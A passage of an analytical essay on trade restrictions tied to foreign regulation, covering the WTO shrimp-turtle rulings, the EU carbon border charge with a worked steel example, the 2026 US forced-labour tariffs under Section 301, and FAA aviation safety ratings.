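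The United States had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort to negotiate with the four complainants before banning their shrimp. It later took part in talks on turtle protection in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just negotiate. The Appellate Body disagreed, because any country in the talks could then have vetoed the American measure by refusing to sign. It required the United States to make comparable efforts in good faith to negotiate with each region. The rulings do not make clear whether a state that negotiated with nobody, and so treated everyone equally, would also fail this test.

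**Equal treatment of countries.** The United States had given 14 countries in and around the Caribbean three years to introduce the device. The complainants had about four months, because an American court ordered the government to extend the ban worldwide by May 1996. The United States had also tried harder to transfer the technology to some countries than to others. It later offered technical help to any government that asked.

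**Due process.** Applicants for certification had no formal hearing, received no written reasons for the decision and could not appeal. The Appellate Body called the procedure "singularly informal and casual". Under the revised guidelines, officials told a government in advance if they were likely to refuse certification, explained why, and gave it a chance to respond.

These tests limit how a state applies an import condition more than what it may demand. The United States kept its ban and its goal, and a poor country still had to protect turtles about as well as the United States did if it wanted unrestricted access to the American market. None of the tests requires the benefit to turtles to outweigh the harm to fishing communities. But the changes helped exporters, because trawler operators who protected turtles could now sell to the United States without waiting for their government to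 pass a law.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU applies its import condition on carbon through a border charge instead of a ban. Factories in the EU must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They receive some allowances free and buy the rest. Foreign factories don't need any, so production could move to countries with weaker climate policies, according to an EU statement reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. This shift, called carbon leakage, would reduce emissions in Europe but have little or no effect on the worldwide total.

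The charge, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), covers iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. The financial obligation began on 1 January 2026; importers had previously only had to report emissions. An importer must surrender one certificate for each tonne of emissions subject to the charge. According to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*, the certificate price follows the average auction price of EU emissions allowances. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) puts it at 82.32 euros for the third quarter of 2026, up from 75.28 in the second.

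An importer owes certificates only for the tonnes left after two deductions. Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that the EU first subtracts an amount that reflects the free allowances its own factories receive, then any carbon price "effectively paid" abroad. The charge is already accruing, but nobody has paid it yet because certificates only go on sale in February 2027. Importers must surrender those for 2026 by 30 September 2027.

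### The charge on one tonne of steel

Suppose an importer buys a tonne of hot-rolled steel coil from each of two foreign blast furnaces in the same country. Some of the figures are real, but the calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The first plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the second emits 1.5 tonnes, and both have verified data.
- The steel enters the EU in the third quarter of 2026, when a certificate costs 82.32 euros.
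- The benchmark for free allowances is 1.370 tonnes per tonne of steel, the figure for blast furnaces in Eurometal's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*.
- EU factories still receive 97.5 per cent of the benchmark free in 2026, with no further correction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) governs this part of the calculation.
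- The exporting country taxes all of the plants' emissions at 10 euros a tonne, without rebates, and the EU deducts the full amount.

| Per tonne of steel | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 2.000 tonnes | 1.500 tonnes |
| Less free-allowance adjustment (1.370 × 0.975) | 1.336 tonnes | 1.336 tonnes |
| Emissions left to charge | 0.664 tonnes | 0.164 tonnes |
| Charge before deduction, at €82.32 a tonne | €54.68 | €13.52 |
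| Less carbon tax paid at home | €20.00 | €15.00 |
| Charge due | €34.68 | None |

The charge is small at first because of the free-allowance adjustment. The EU plans to phase out free allowances in these industries by 2034. Without them, and with the same emissions and prices, the charge on the first plant's steel would be 164.64 euros, or 144.64 euros after the deduction.

A European plant with the same emissions as the first plant, and the same share of free allowances, would also pay 54.68 euros if it bought its remaining allowances at 82.32 euros each. The foreign plant pays 20 euros of this at home, and the importer pays the remaining 34.68 euros. The deduction prevents the two governments from charging twice for the same emissions, and a high enough carbon price abroad would reduce the border charge to zero.

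The EU's carbon charge on imports therefore depends on how strictly the EU treats its own producers. If the EU lets the price of its allowances fall, the price of import certificates falls too, and if it gives its factories more free allowances under the benchmark, importers owe fewer certificates. The US shrimp ban had no such link. The United States could in principle have stopped requiring turtle excluder devices on its own trawlers and kept the ban, though it would then have lost its legal defence.

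Unlike countervailing duties on weak regulation, the formula also has a baseline for measuring a foreign producer's advantage. That baseline is the EU's own carbon price, which does not measure the damage emissions cause. The certificate price rose by more than 9 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, with no matching rise in the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Other countries have not agreed that the EU's price is the right one.

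### A charge on products and a sanction on a country

The two plants in the example have the same government and carbon tax, but the second plant's steel incurs no charge because it is cleaner. Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (2026), an article about Turkish exporters, notes that the cleaner of two plants making the same product gains a cost advantage. A manager can reduce the charge by changing the furnace, even if the government does not change the law. The charge does not affect the country's exports of shirts and rice to the EU.

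A sanction on a whole economy would fall on both plants equally, and perhaps on the shirts and rice too, until the government changed its policy. It would be meant to put pressure on the government, so it might have to exceed the cost of the emissions. The arbitrators in the aircraft dispute added 20 per cent to Brazil's countermeasures against Canada for a similar reason. The border charge has no such addition for plants with verified data, and it does not rise if their government refuses to cooperate.

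It also puts less pressure on that government. A company with one clean plant and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest at home or in Asia, without reducing its emissions. The charge also doesn't cover emissions from goods that never enter the EU.

An importer without verified emissions data must use default values, which National Law Review describes as varying by product and country of origin, with mark-ups that rise over time. Goods from a clean plant that cannot document its emissions are then charged according to its country's figure, which narrows the difference between judging a product and judging a country. In December 2025, OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* reported a sale of Indian hot-rolled coil for about 430 euros a tonne, to which the default values would add 270 euros. The first plant in the example would owe 34.68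 euros.

Suttle (2014), in *Equality in Global Commerce*, gives a philosophical reason why this difference matters. He distinguishes measures that pursue their goals specifically by regulating international commerce from domestic measures that merely affect foreigners. A state can justify a domestic measure by its right to govern itself, as long as it respects foreigners' basic rights and their capacity for self-government. Measures aimed at foreign commerce need a stronger justification, based on global equality or on goals that the affected foreigners share.

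A sanction meant to change another country's law belongs in the second group. The carbon charge is harder to classify, because it applies only to imports but extends to them a cost that European factories already pay. If it needs the stronger justification, the EU can point out that nearly every country has endorsed the goal of limiting climate change in treaties. Those treaties do not require every country to pay the same cost per tonne of emissions, and developing countries object to the charge on this ground.

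### Different responsibilities and lost revenue

Under the UN climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", all countries should protect the climate, but rich countries, which have emitted more and can afford more, should take the lead. The border charge does not reflect this difference, since a tonne of emissions costs the same whether the plant is in a rich country or a poor one. Raja describes strong opposition from many developing countries in the WTO's environment committee.

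The EU can point out that it has not set India or any other country an emissions target, and that it charges only for goods sold in Europe. *Mogelpackung aus Brüssel*, a taz article critical of the charge, accepts that it is formally not a penalty on Indian firms, because it applies generally to covered imports from outside the EU. The EU can also argue that a charge that varied with the exporting country's wealth might encourage steelmakers to move to exempt countries, which would bring back carbon leakage.

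The second reply is weakest for the poorest countries, whose exports are usually too small to cause much leakage and whose firms may be unable to measure their emissions. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* concludes that the charge is broadly compatible with WTO law but does not adequately respect differentiated responsibilities, and recommends different treatment for the least developed countries. The shrimp ruling partly supports this recommendation, because the Appellate Body recognised that treating countries in different conditions identically can itself be discrimination.

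Another objection concerns who keeps the money. In the example, the exporting country collects 20 euros on the first plant's steel and Europe collects 34.68 euros. If the country raised its carbon tax from 10 to about 27 euros a tonne, it would collect the whole 54.68 euros itself. This is a reasonable answer for a country that can run a carbon tax, but it means conceding that the charge rewards governments for copying European policy. It does not help a government that lacks the means to run such a tax. The EU could meet the objection more fully by returning the revenue to poor countries.

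India's carbon trading scheme gives credits to companies that reduce their emissions below a target. Shukla and Shandilya (2026) explain in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* that the scheme may not qualify for the EU's deduction, because a company that just meets its target may have paid nothing for its remaining emissions, so there may be no carbon price to deduct.

This resembles the original fault in the shrimp measure, which insisted on one method. The United States has a similar complaint. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, said the charge discriminates against American manufacturers even though American environmental standards are among the highest in the world.

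The EU has a good partial answer, because any policy that makes steel cleaner also reduces the emissions on which the importer pays. A country can lower the charge by regulating furnaces, subsidising clean power or taxing carbon. But for the emissions that remain, the importer can deduct only a carbon price already paid, not the cost of complying with regulations, however expensive. European plants, too, pay for their remaining emissions on top of the cost of other regulations.

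### Disguised protection

Environment minister Bhupender Yadav said before the COP31 climate summit in Turkey that India would keep its position on the charge, according to Channel 24's *Індія кинула виклик Євросоюзу*, a summary of a Euronews report. The trade minister, Piyush Goyal, compared the charge to a 50 per cent duty on steel. That rate is far too high for the first plant in the example, whose charge of 34.68 euros would be about 8 per cent of the 430-euro price in the Indian sale. For the shipment in that sale, the charge would be about 63 per cent if calculated with default values.

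The paperwork is also a burden. Chandan Steel, an Indian company that makes 120,000 tonnes of stainless steel a year and sells 35 per cent of it in the EU, told taz that it had lost some small European customers because of the added cost and administration. Collecting emissions data from suppliers and paying for independent verification are harder for small firms than for large ones.

China's commerce ministry opened a public consultation on the EU's carbon border charge on 1 December 2026. According to SteelOrbis' *China launches public consultation on impact of EU CBAM* (2026), the ministry asked whether the charge breaks trade agreements or discriminates against Chinese companies, and how China could respond. It also asked about the EU's plan to extend the charge to products made from the covered materials. The extension could cover washing machines and car parts, which would require data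 from longer supply chains.

The EU replies that the charge is a climate measure that treats European and foreign producers even-handedly. The deduction for foreign carbon taxes and the link to allowance prices support this, because a government interested only in protection would have no reason to offer the deduction. But European steelmakers do benefit from the charge, and the EU openly intends to keep them from losing sales to less regulated rivals. The measure addresses both competitive harm and cross-border harm, and we can't tell from its formula alone which mattered more to the governments that adopted it. The high default values are most open to suspicion because, although they encourage importers to obtain real data, they also keep out steel from producers who cannot supply it.

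### Russia's case at the WTO

As of early December 2026, Russia appears to be the only country to have challenged the charge in WTO dispute settlement. It requested consultations in May 2025. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU told the WTO that it had refused the request because of Russia's war against Ukraine, and that Russia could not expect to rely on WTO rules for better access to the EU market while the war continued.

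The EU argued that a state breaking the UN Charter should not benefit from trade rules. This is broader than an argument about Russia's own compliance, because the EU did not claim that Russia had failed to price carbon. WTO procedure allowed the EU to block Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026, but not the second. The WTO established the panel on 25 September, and EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia* reports that the EU will take part to show its support for the trading system.

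TASS's *Russia appeals to WTO to resolve dispute over EU carbon regulations* gives the Russian economy ministry's view that the charge uses climate policy to create artificial advantages for EU producers. According to Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, Russia's main legal claims are that the certificates are an additional charge above the EU's tariff ceilings, that the rules may treat similar products differently according to origin, and that the registration and reporting requirements unlawfully restrict imports.

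To answer the tariff ceiling claim, the EU could rely on a GATT provision that permits a border charge equivalent to an internal tax on similar domestic goods. A panel would have to decide whether the obligation to buy allowances counts as such a tax. If it does not, or if Russia wins on another claim, the EU would need the exception for natural resources and have to pass the tests from the shrimp case. It has a strong argument on domestic restrictions, since its own factories also pay. Its default values are more vulnerable, because they apply a national figure to individual plants. The EU can answer that any plant may avoid them by supplying verified data, much as a trawler in an uncertified country could document its use of the turtle device.

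Russia also claims that the free allowances are a prohibited export subsidy. The EU gives them to industries at risk of carbon leakage, and it measures this risk partly by how much an industry trades. Since exports count as trade, Russia argues that the benefit depends on exporting. But imports count as well, so an industry that exports nothing can qualify if it faces enough competition from imports. This makes Russia's argument doubtful, even if the allowances count as a subsidy.

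Russia's economy minister said in November 2026 that more than 20 countries had joined the dispute, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United States (Interfax, *Решетников сообщил об интересе участников ВТО к спору России с ЕС*). They are third parties, which can give the panel their views without supporting Russia, and some are preparing their own carbon border charges. The case could take years, and an appeal could block the result because the Appellate Body cannot hear it.

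## The US tariffs of 2026 on 60 economies

On 24 July 2026 the United States began charging an extra duty of 10 or 12.5 per cent on most goods from 60 economies. It said that their governments had either not banned imports made with forced labour or not enforced a ban. The duties depend on the exporting country's law, whereas the EU's carbon charge depends on what a particular plant emits.

The standard is unusual because it concerns what a country imports, not how it treats its own workers. Even if no pump factory in Norway uses forced labour, the US still charges a 12.5 per cent tariff on Norwegian pumps, because Norway has no law to keep out goods produced by forced labour in third countries, such as cotton. A country with forced labour in its own factories can qualify for the lower rate by promising to ban such imports.

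### From emergency tariffs to Section 301

In April 2025 President Trump used an emergency powers law to put a 10 per cent tariff on all imports and higher tariffs on about 60 countries. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the law did not allow these tariffs. The administration then imposed a 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs for 150 days. That authority was due to run out on 24 July.

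On 12 March the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts American trade policy, opened 60 investigations under another part of the same act, Section 301. USTR invited comments and announced hearings in its notice, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations of Acts, Policies, and Practices* (2026). It had already said in a fact sheet that none of the 60 economies appeared to have both adopted and effectively enforced a ban. USTR had chosen the economies, which supply 99.4 per cent of US imports, by their trade with the United States rather than by evidence about forced labour in each.

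Section 301(b) lets USTR act against foreign practices that are "unreasonable or discriminatory" and that burden or restrict US commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international agreement (legal commentary published by Mondaq, 2026). One example in the statute is a persistent pattern of conduct that permits forced labour. But USTR cannot treat such conduct as unreasonable if the country has made "significant and tangible overall advancement" on the problem, or if the practices are consistent with its level of economic development. USTR found that neither defence applied to any of the 60 economies.

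The statutory example doesn't fit these cases well. It describes a government that permits forced labour, whereas USTR objected to governments that let in goods made with forced labour elsewhere. USTR can rely on the general word "unreasonable", but it is then applying a broad power to a subject that Congress covered more narrowly.

Section 301 also gives USTR more discretion over unreasonable practices than over violations of trade agreements. When a foreign government violates an agreement, USTR must normally act, and its action must match the value of the burden on US commerce. When a practice is merely unreasonable, USTR may choose whether to act, and the statute does not require the action to match the burden.

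### The June findings

On 2 June USTR (2026) found against all 60 economies. It said that 54 had no effective ban and that the other six (Canada, Ecuador, the European Union, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan) had bans but did not effectively enforce them.

It called these failures unreasonable because they undermine the universal aim of eliminating forced labour, let firms that use forced labour produce more cheaply, reduce the profits of firms that do not, and help goods get around existing bans.

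The last reason is the most persuasive. Suppose forced labourers pick cotton, a mill in a second country spins it, and a factory in a third country sews it into shirts for the American market. US customs officers may not be able to tell where the cotton came from. If the second country banned such cotton, the mill would have to buy from elsewhere. *The Section 301 Forced Labor Import Ban Report* (2026), a detailed critique on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, says that USTR's case studies of cotton and of polysilicon, a material for solar panels, show how goods take such routes. This is a good reason to want bans in countries that process risky materials, but a much weaker one for countries that sell the United States mostly fish or oil.

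USTR described the burden on US commerce as competitive harm. It said American firms that import parts must spend money checking their suppliers, while foreign rivals may buy cheaper parts made with forced labour and undersell them in the United States and elsewhere. It added that honest foreign producers, unable to compete at home with forced-labour goods, send more of their own goods to the United States. American buyers would gain from those extra imports, but the statute's test concerns commerce, and USTR counted the pressure on domestic producers.

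USTR judged enforcement by comparing each country's seizures with those of the United States and by looking for eight features of an effective ban, such as a public list of offending firms. According to a second commentary on Mondaq (2026), Canada had intercepted 50 shipments and seized 2, while the United States had denied entry to 6,386 in the same period. The comparison does not adjust for the size of the two markets, but the gap is far too large for size to explain.

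The finding against the European Union is harder to defend, because USTR faulted it for failing to enforce a ban that was not yet due to apply. The EU plans to start enforcing the ban by December 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's Tariffs Put a Spotlight on Forced Labor. It Isn't Going Away*.

### The July duties

USTR proposed the two rates in June, in USTR's *Notice of Determinations and Request for Comments Concerning Actions in Section 301* (2026). It received more than 1,600 comments by the deadline of 6 July, heard over 100 witnesses, and issued its final decision on 23 July. USTR (2026) set out the rates as follows:

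| Economies | Extra duty | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 17, including Canada, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom | 10% | A ban, a promise of one in a trade deal with the United States, or a partial ban |
| The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan | 10% or 12.5%, less the ordinary duty | Details in the official notice |
| The other 38, including Australia, Brazil, China and Norway | 12.5% | None of the grounds for the lower rate |

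For the five economies in the middle row, the ordinary duty counts towards the rate. If the United States already charges 4 per cent on a Swiss product and the rate is 10 per cent, the extra duty is 6 per cent.

Honduras, India, Jordan and Sri Lanka moved from 12.5 per cent in the June proposal to 10 per cent in July.

The tariffs have broad exemptions, including civil aircraft, medicines, steel, aluminium, copper, vehicles, wood products and semiconductors, according to the customs broker GHY's *Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on 60 Economies, Effective July 24* (2026). Canadian goods that enter duty-free under the USMCA are also exempt, as are goods that the United States cannot produce in sufficient quantity. USTR also exempted certain products of 13 economies to encourage those economies to adopt bans or keep promises to do so.

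Kelley Drye (2026) reports that the final action included quotas for certain countries on clothing and textiles. The June version of this scheme lowered the duty for countries that buy American textile inputs. This condition has some connection with the stated aim, because a shirt made of American cotton is less likely to contain cotton picked by forced labourers abroad, but it also helps sell American cotton.

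### The size of the duty

The blog's critique mentions only one figure for the harm to American firms. USTR said that checking suppliers costs them as much as a 2.5 per cent tariff, citing a study by the research institute RAND for the Department of Homeland Security. The blog objects that RAND actually measured how far a 2021 American law on goods from Xinjiang, in China, had reduced imports. If so, the figure describes the effect of an American law on trade and is little evidence of what firms spend on compliance or what foreign governments did.

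Even if the figure is right, the duties are much larger. Suppose an American manufacturer sells a pump for 100 dollars and uses 40 dollars' worth of imported parts. A cost equivalent to a 2.5 per cent tariff on those parts would be 1 dollar, while the duty on a rival 90-dollar pump from Norway would be 11.25 dollars.

The rates also do not vary with the amount of forced labour in a country's exports or imports. Goods from Norway and China face the same 12.5 per cent rate. In June 2026 US customs issued new orders to detain copper products from Serbia and clothing from Jordan because of evidence of forced labour, as USTR noted in its July fact sheet. Serbian copper is not subject to the forced-labour duty, because Serbia is not one of the 60 economies and copper is exempt in any case. Jordan's rate went down the following month.

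Individual firms cannot reduce the duty either. *US faces broad opposition to proposed tariffs on 60 economies* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes LaCrosse Technology, a Wisconsin company that said auditors had certified its Chinese supply chain. Such certification does not lower the duty on its goods. The revised American rules on shrimp were more flexible, since they let in individual shipments from uncertified countries.

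A defender of the duties could reply that they are meant to change foreign laws, not to offset a cost. The arbitrators in the aircraft dispute accepted that a countermeasure may exceed the harm if necessary to make a state comply. But the justification for such a duty ends when the state complies, so it matters what a government gets for adopting a ban.

### What a new import ban is worth

A country that adopts or promises a ban can have its tariff rate cut from 12.5 to 10 per cent. On a 90-dollar pump, this lowers the duty from 11.25 to 9 dollars. Four fifths of the penalty for having no ban therefore remains after the country adopts one.

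In principle, the rest of the tariff should end once the country enforces its ban effectively. USTR asks for a law that compels observance "in a way that produces a desired effect", but it has not said how many seizures would be enough. The United States says it is the only country that has met the standard. A government deciding whether to pay for inspectors, laboratories and lawsuits therefore knows that a promise will lower its tariff by 2.5 percentage points, but can't tell whether enforcement will lower it further.

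Thirteen economies, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Jordan, also received product exemptions. If the exempt goods are important exports, the exemptions could benefit these economies more than the difference between the two rates. Whether or not a country has changed its law, Section 301 duties expire after four years unless the US government renews them.

### The American record

The United States has the standard it demands of others. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 prohibits imports made with forced labour. According to *Forced Labor* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, customs officials can detain goods when information reasonably but not conclusively indicates forced labour. Under the law on Xinjiang, officials presume that goods from the region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. In 2024 officials stopped Volkswagen vehicles because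 of a single part.

By August 2026 US officials had investigated about 44,000 shipments under the Xinjiang law and turned away nearly 27,000, according to Hindustan Times. No figures in the dispute suggest that any of the 60 economies has investigated or turned away nearly as many.

USTR says the United States has prohibited such imports for nearly a century, but until 2016 Section 307 exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. The July duties have a similar exemption.

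The International Economic Law and Policy Blog disputes that American enforcement is effective. It cites an estimate that the United States imports $196.6 billion of goods a year at risk of involving forced labour, and complaints from members of Congress about weak enforcement against textiles. At the time of USTR's report, the United States had 55 detention orders and 8 formal findings in force, and in the past decade it had modified 16 after importers showed they had dealt with the problem. The blog argues that USTR's case is contradictory because it requires the American ban to work, so that American firms bear a cost their rivals escape, but also requires forced-labour goods to be common in the American market.

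The blog overstates the contradiction. A ban can impose real costs on careful importers and still miss a lot of goods, especially those that pass through other countries first. Nobody has traced the "at risk" goods to forced labour, either. But the argument does expose a double standard. If a ban can be effective while billions of dollars' worth of suspect goods get through, USTR cannot infer that other countries' bans are ineffective just because suspect goods enter those countries.

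Prison labour is more awkward for the United States. Section 307 defines forced labour in nearly the same words as the International Labour Organization's Convention 29, but the convention also covers forced labour that benefits private companies. An American advisory panel concluded that the country could not ratify the convention without changing its law, because private companies run some of its prisons and may profit from the work done there. The blog says that people in private prisons who volunteer to work earn a dollar a day, and that some of the food and other goods they produce reaches the market. It also cites estimates that between 50,000 and 1.1 million people in the United States are in forced labour, some of them in farming and manufacturing. Section 307 bars imports made by foreign convicts, so some of the goods American prisoners make would be illegal to import if they came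 from a prison abroad.

USTR could answer that it asked other governments only to ban imports made with forced labour, as the United States does, and not to eliminate forced labour at home. But USTR justified the ban on the grounds that forced labour should be eliminated everywhere and that firms using it have an unfair advantage. An American exporter that profits from forced labour has the same advantage over foreign rivals.

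### The same treatment for American goods

The United States has not said that it would accept a similar duty on its own exports, and it would probably object. The European Union could, for example, put a 10 per cent duty on nearly all American goods until the United States ratified Convention 29. Following the American example at each step, it could call American prison practices unreasonable, say that they burden European producers, choose the rate itself and decide when the United States had done enough.

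American reactions to the EU's carbon charge suggest how such a duty would be received. The chair of the House Budget Committee called the charge discriminatory, although it is much narrower than such a duty and European factories face an equivalent cost.

Section 301 does not require the United States to be open to the same sanctions it imposes. The legal test is whether foreign practices burden American commerce, and it does not cover burdens that American practices place on other countries' commerce. USTR says the duties help to "restore reciprocity", which here means removing foreign barriers to American exports.

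### Pressure or pretext

Supporters of the duties argue that gentler methods have failed. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that decades of moral persuasion had not removed forced labour from supply chains. Newton (2026), in *From condemnation to consequences on forced labor*, makes the same argument with figures from the International Labour Organization, which estimates that 27.6 million people are in forced labour on any given day. The estimate had risen by 2.7 million despite years of aid, reporting rules and diplomacy. The increase shows that these methods did not solve the problem, but not that tariffs will. Nobody knows how much higher the number would have been without the earlier efforts.

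The pressure has had some effect on legislation. By July, ten trading partners had promised bans in trade deals with the United States, and USTR said others had enacted them in the preceding weeks. Canada's government proposed a tougher law about a week after the June findings. *Now Is the Moment to Eradicate Forced Labor*, a Common Dreams article by the head of a group that investigates labour abuses, says more than a quarter of the world's countries now have a ban. The 27 members of the European Union, whose common ban came before the investigations, would make up roughly half of that count if it includes them.

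None of this shows yet that fewer people are in forced labour. A government that wants the lower duty can pass a law and do little to enforce it. The promise of further relief was supposed to prevent this, but it is vague.

Critics think the duties were mainly a way to bring back the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Linking Forced Labor to Trade Competition* welcomed the attention to forced labour, but expected the investigations to serve as a new pretext for many of the old tariffs. The timing supports this view. EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026) notes that the duties took effect as the temporary 10 per cent tariffs were about to expire, and that the lower of the two new rates was also 10 per cent.

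The administration was interested in forced labour before 2026, and had obtained promises of import bans from Canada and Mexico when it negotiated the USMCA. A government can also care about forced labour and want the money. The design of the tariffs is better evidence of the administration's priorities than its statements are. Tariffs aimed only at forced labour would have focused on high-risk goods and been lifted for countries that complied. These tariffs cover almost all trade and reach every major supplier, which would suit a government that needed revenue or bargaining power.

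### Section 301 at the WTO

The European Union challenged Section 301 itself at the WTO in the 1990s. A WTO member that believes another has broken the rules must use the dispute procedure and may not decide the case for itself. In December 1999 a panel found that the law's wording let USTR reach its own verdict before the procedure had finished, which would normally be a breach. The panel cleared the law because the United States had formally undertaken to wait for WTO rulings, but warned that the result would change if the United States abandoned that undertaking.

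The forced-labour duties partly avoid this ruling. No WTO agreement requires a ban on imports made with forced labour, so the United States can say that it has not judged whether anyone broke WTO rules. But it must still meet its own WTO commitments. The extra duties take many products above the American tariff ceilings, and charging some countries 10 per cent, others 12.5 per cent and the rest nothing is hard to reconcile with most-favoured-nation treatment.

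In 2020, a panel ruled on similar duties that the United States had imposed on Chinese goods under Section 301, in a dispute over technology and intellectual property. It found that the duties broke both obligations. The United States argued that they protected public morals, because it considered China's conduct a kind of theft. The panel did not rule out that defence in principle, but held that the United States had not explained how taxing the products it had chosen served that aim.

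Forced labour is a much clearer moral concern than the licensing of technology, so the United States would have less difficulty justifying its aim this time. It would still have difficulty connecting the duty to the products, because most of the goods subject to the duty have no known link to forced labour. Similarly, the exception for products of prison labour could support the ban in Section 307, which applies to particular goods, but it would not easily cover a duty on every Norwegian pump.

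The United States consulted 46 of the 60 governments and held two rounds of hearings, so it did better on negotiation and procedure than when it first restricted shrimp imports. It did worse on flexibility, because it accepts no alternative to an import ban, however little forced labour a country's trade involves.

A ruling would be hard to enforce because the United States could block it by appealing, as it did with the 2020 decision. China's commerce ministry called the new investigations "highly unilateral, arbitrary, and discriminatory", according to TaiyangNews' *USTR Launches New Section 301 Investigations*, and officials in Australia, the European Union and South Africa also objected to the plan. Brazil, whose goods are subject to the 12.5 per cent rate and a separate Section 301 action, asked in November 2026 for a WTO panel on additional American duties.

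### The court case and the November proposals

The duties faced a more immediate threat in American courts. Four small businesses and 25 Democratic-led states sued, and three judges of the Court of International Trade heard the case in the autumn. Global News' *U.S. trade court scrutinizes Trump's forced labour tariffs* describes the arguments. Pratik Shah, the businesses' lawyer, said USTR had skipped the country-by-country findings the law requires, though it had written separate reports during Trump's first term. Eric Hamilton, the government's lawyer, said the government did not have to prove a burden on commerce "with metaphysical certainty".

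The judges asked Shah whether he simply wanted "more paper". They asked Hamilton whether the government was ignoring the statute's detailed provisions on forced labour in favour of its general ones. The second question is more serious, because a fuller explanation could supply missing detail but would not help if USTR lacked the authority to impose the duties. The court could strike the duties down or tell USTR to explain them better, as it did with some tariffs in Trump's first term. It does not appear to have ruled by early December.

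On 25 November USTR proposed a further set of Section 301 duties, this time on 14 economies that it accused of building more factories than the market needs. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) points out that these findings, unlike those on forced labour, are specific to each economy. For most of them, the proposed rate is a total that already includes the forced-labour duty. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares the totals with the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down:

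| Economy | Forced-labour duty | Proposed total | Former emergency tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| European Union | 10% or 12.5%, less ordinary duty | 15%, with ordinary duty | 15%, with ordinary duty |
| India | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Thailand | 12.5% | 18% | 19% |
| Vietnam | 12.5% | 35% | 20% |

The proposals are open to comment until 5 January 2027, and several rates could fall if the country concerned reaches a trade deal. *Trump's Newest Tariffs, Explained* (hrnews1, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that the November duties were also meant to help replace lost revenue.

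The totals could remove whatever incentive the forced-labour duties still provide. Suppose Bangladesh adopts a ban, enforces it well and persuades USTR to drop the 10 per cent duty. If the United States keeps the total at 18 per cent, Bangladesh's exporters will pay the same as before.

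## Restrictions tied to agreed standards: aviation and the ozone layer

The American duties of July 2026 penalise governments for missing a standard that the United States chose by itself. In aviation and the protection of the ozone layer, states restrict dealings with lax jurisdictions under minimum standards that many governments have agreed on, and the restrictions cover only the dangerous activity. For example, a country with too few aircraft inspectors may lose flights but can still export coffee.

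### Aviation ratings

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards in areas such as pilot licensing and the operation and airworthiness of aircraft. Each government supervises its own airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a foreign country can meet ICAO standards, but does not assess its individual airlines, according to the agency's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The FAA looks at eight elements of oversight, including the country's aviation law, the training of its technical staff, its licensing and inspections, and how it deals with safety problems.

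The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep the American routes they already fly but may not add new ones, and they may face more inspections on the ground. American airlines also may not sell seats on these airlines' flights under an American flight number (codesharing).

Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA reassessed it in October 2018, discussed the results with Costa Rican officials in February 2019, and then moved it to Category 2. A country can receive this rating if its aviation authority lacks expertise or trained staff, keeps poor records or inspects airlines badly. Costa Rican airlines could continue their existing service to the United States but could not add new service. By 18 April 2025, Costa Rica was back in Category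 1 and Bangladesh was in Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

Category 1 carries none of these restrictions, so a government that fixes its oversight gets full relief. A country that adopts an import ban on forced-labour goods, however, still pays four fifths of the American duty. Costa Rica's restoration to Category 1 suggests that it corrected its faults, although it may have done so partly to protect its own passengers.

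The rating is a form of jurisdictional certification, so a careful airline suffers for its government's failings, as did the shrimp fishermen who used the approved device but came from an uncertified country. The practice is easier to justify in aviation, because an airline's safety depends on years of maintenance and training that someone has to supervise at home. An importing state can test a pump when it arrives, but an inspector cannot check these at the airport gate.

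The rule that existing flights may continue is harder to explain. If the Costa Rican authority could not be relied on to supervise a new route to Texas, it could not be relied on to supervise an old one to Florida either. Extra inspections may reduce the danger, but the limit on growth seems mostly to put pressure on the government. It may also help American airlines, which remain free to expand on the same routes. The FAA is part of a government with a commercial interest in the ratings, and ICAO's standards are the main protection against their abuse.

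Another government could also use those standards to judge the FAA, so the United States could face the same scrutiny. The consequences would still differ, because a small country usually needs its American routes more than the United States needs routes to that country. FAA (2022) announced changes intended to make the programme more transparent and increase contact with foreign authorities before and after assessments. The agency invited public comment on changes of this kind in August 2024.

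### Trade bans under the Montreal Protocol

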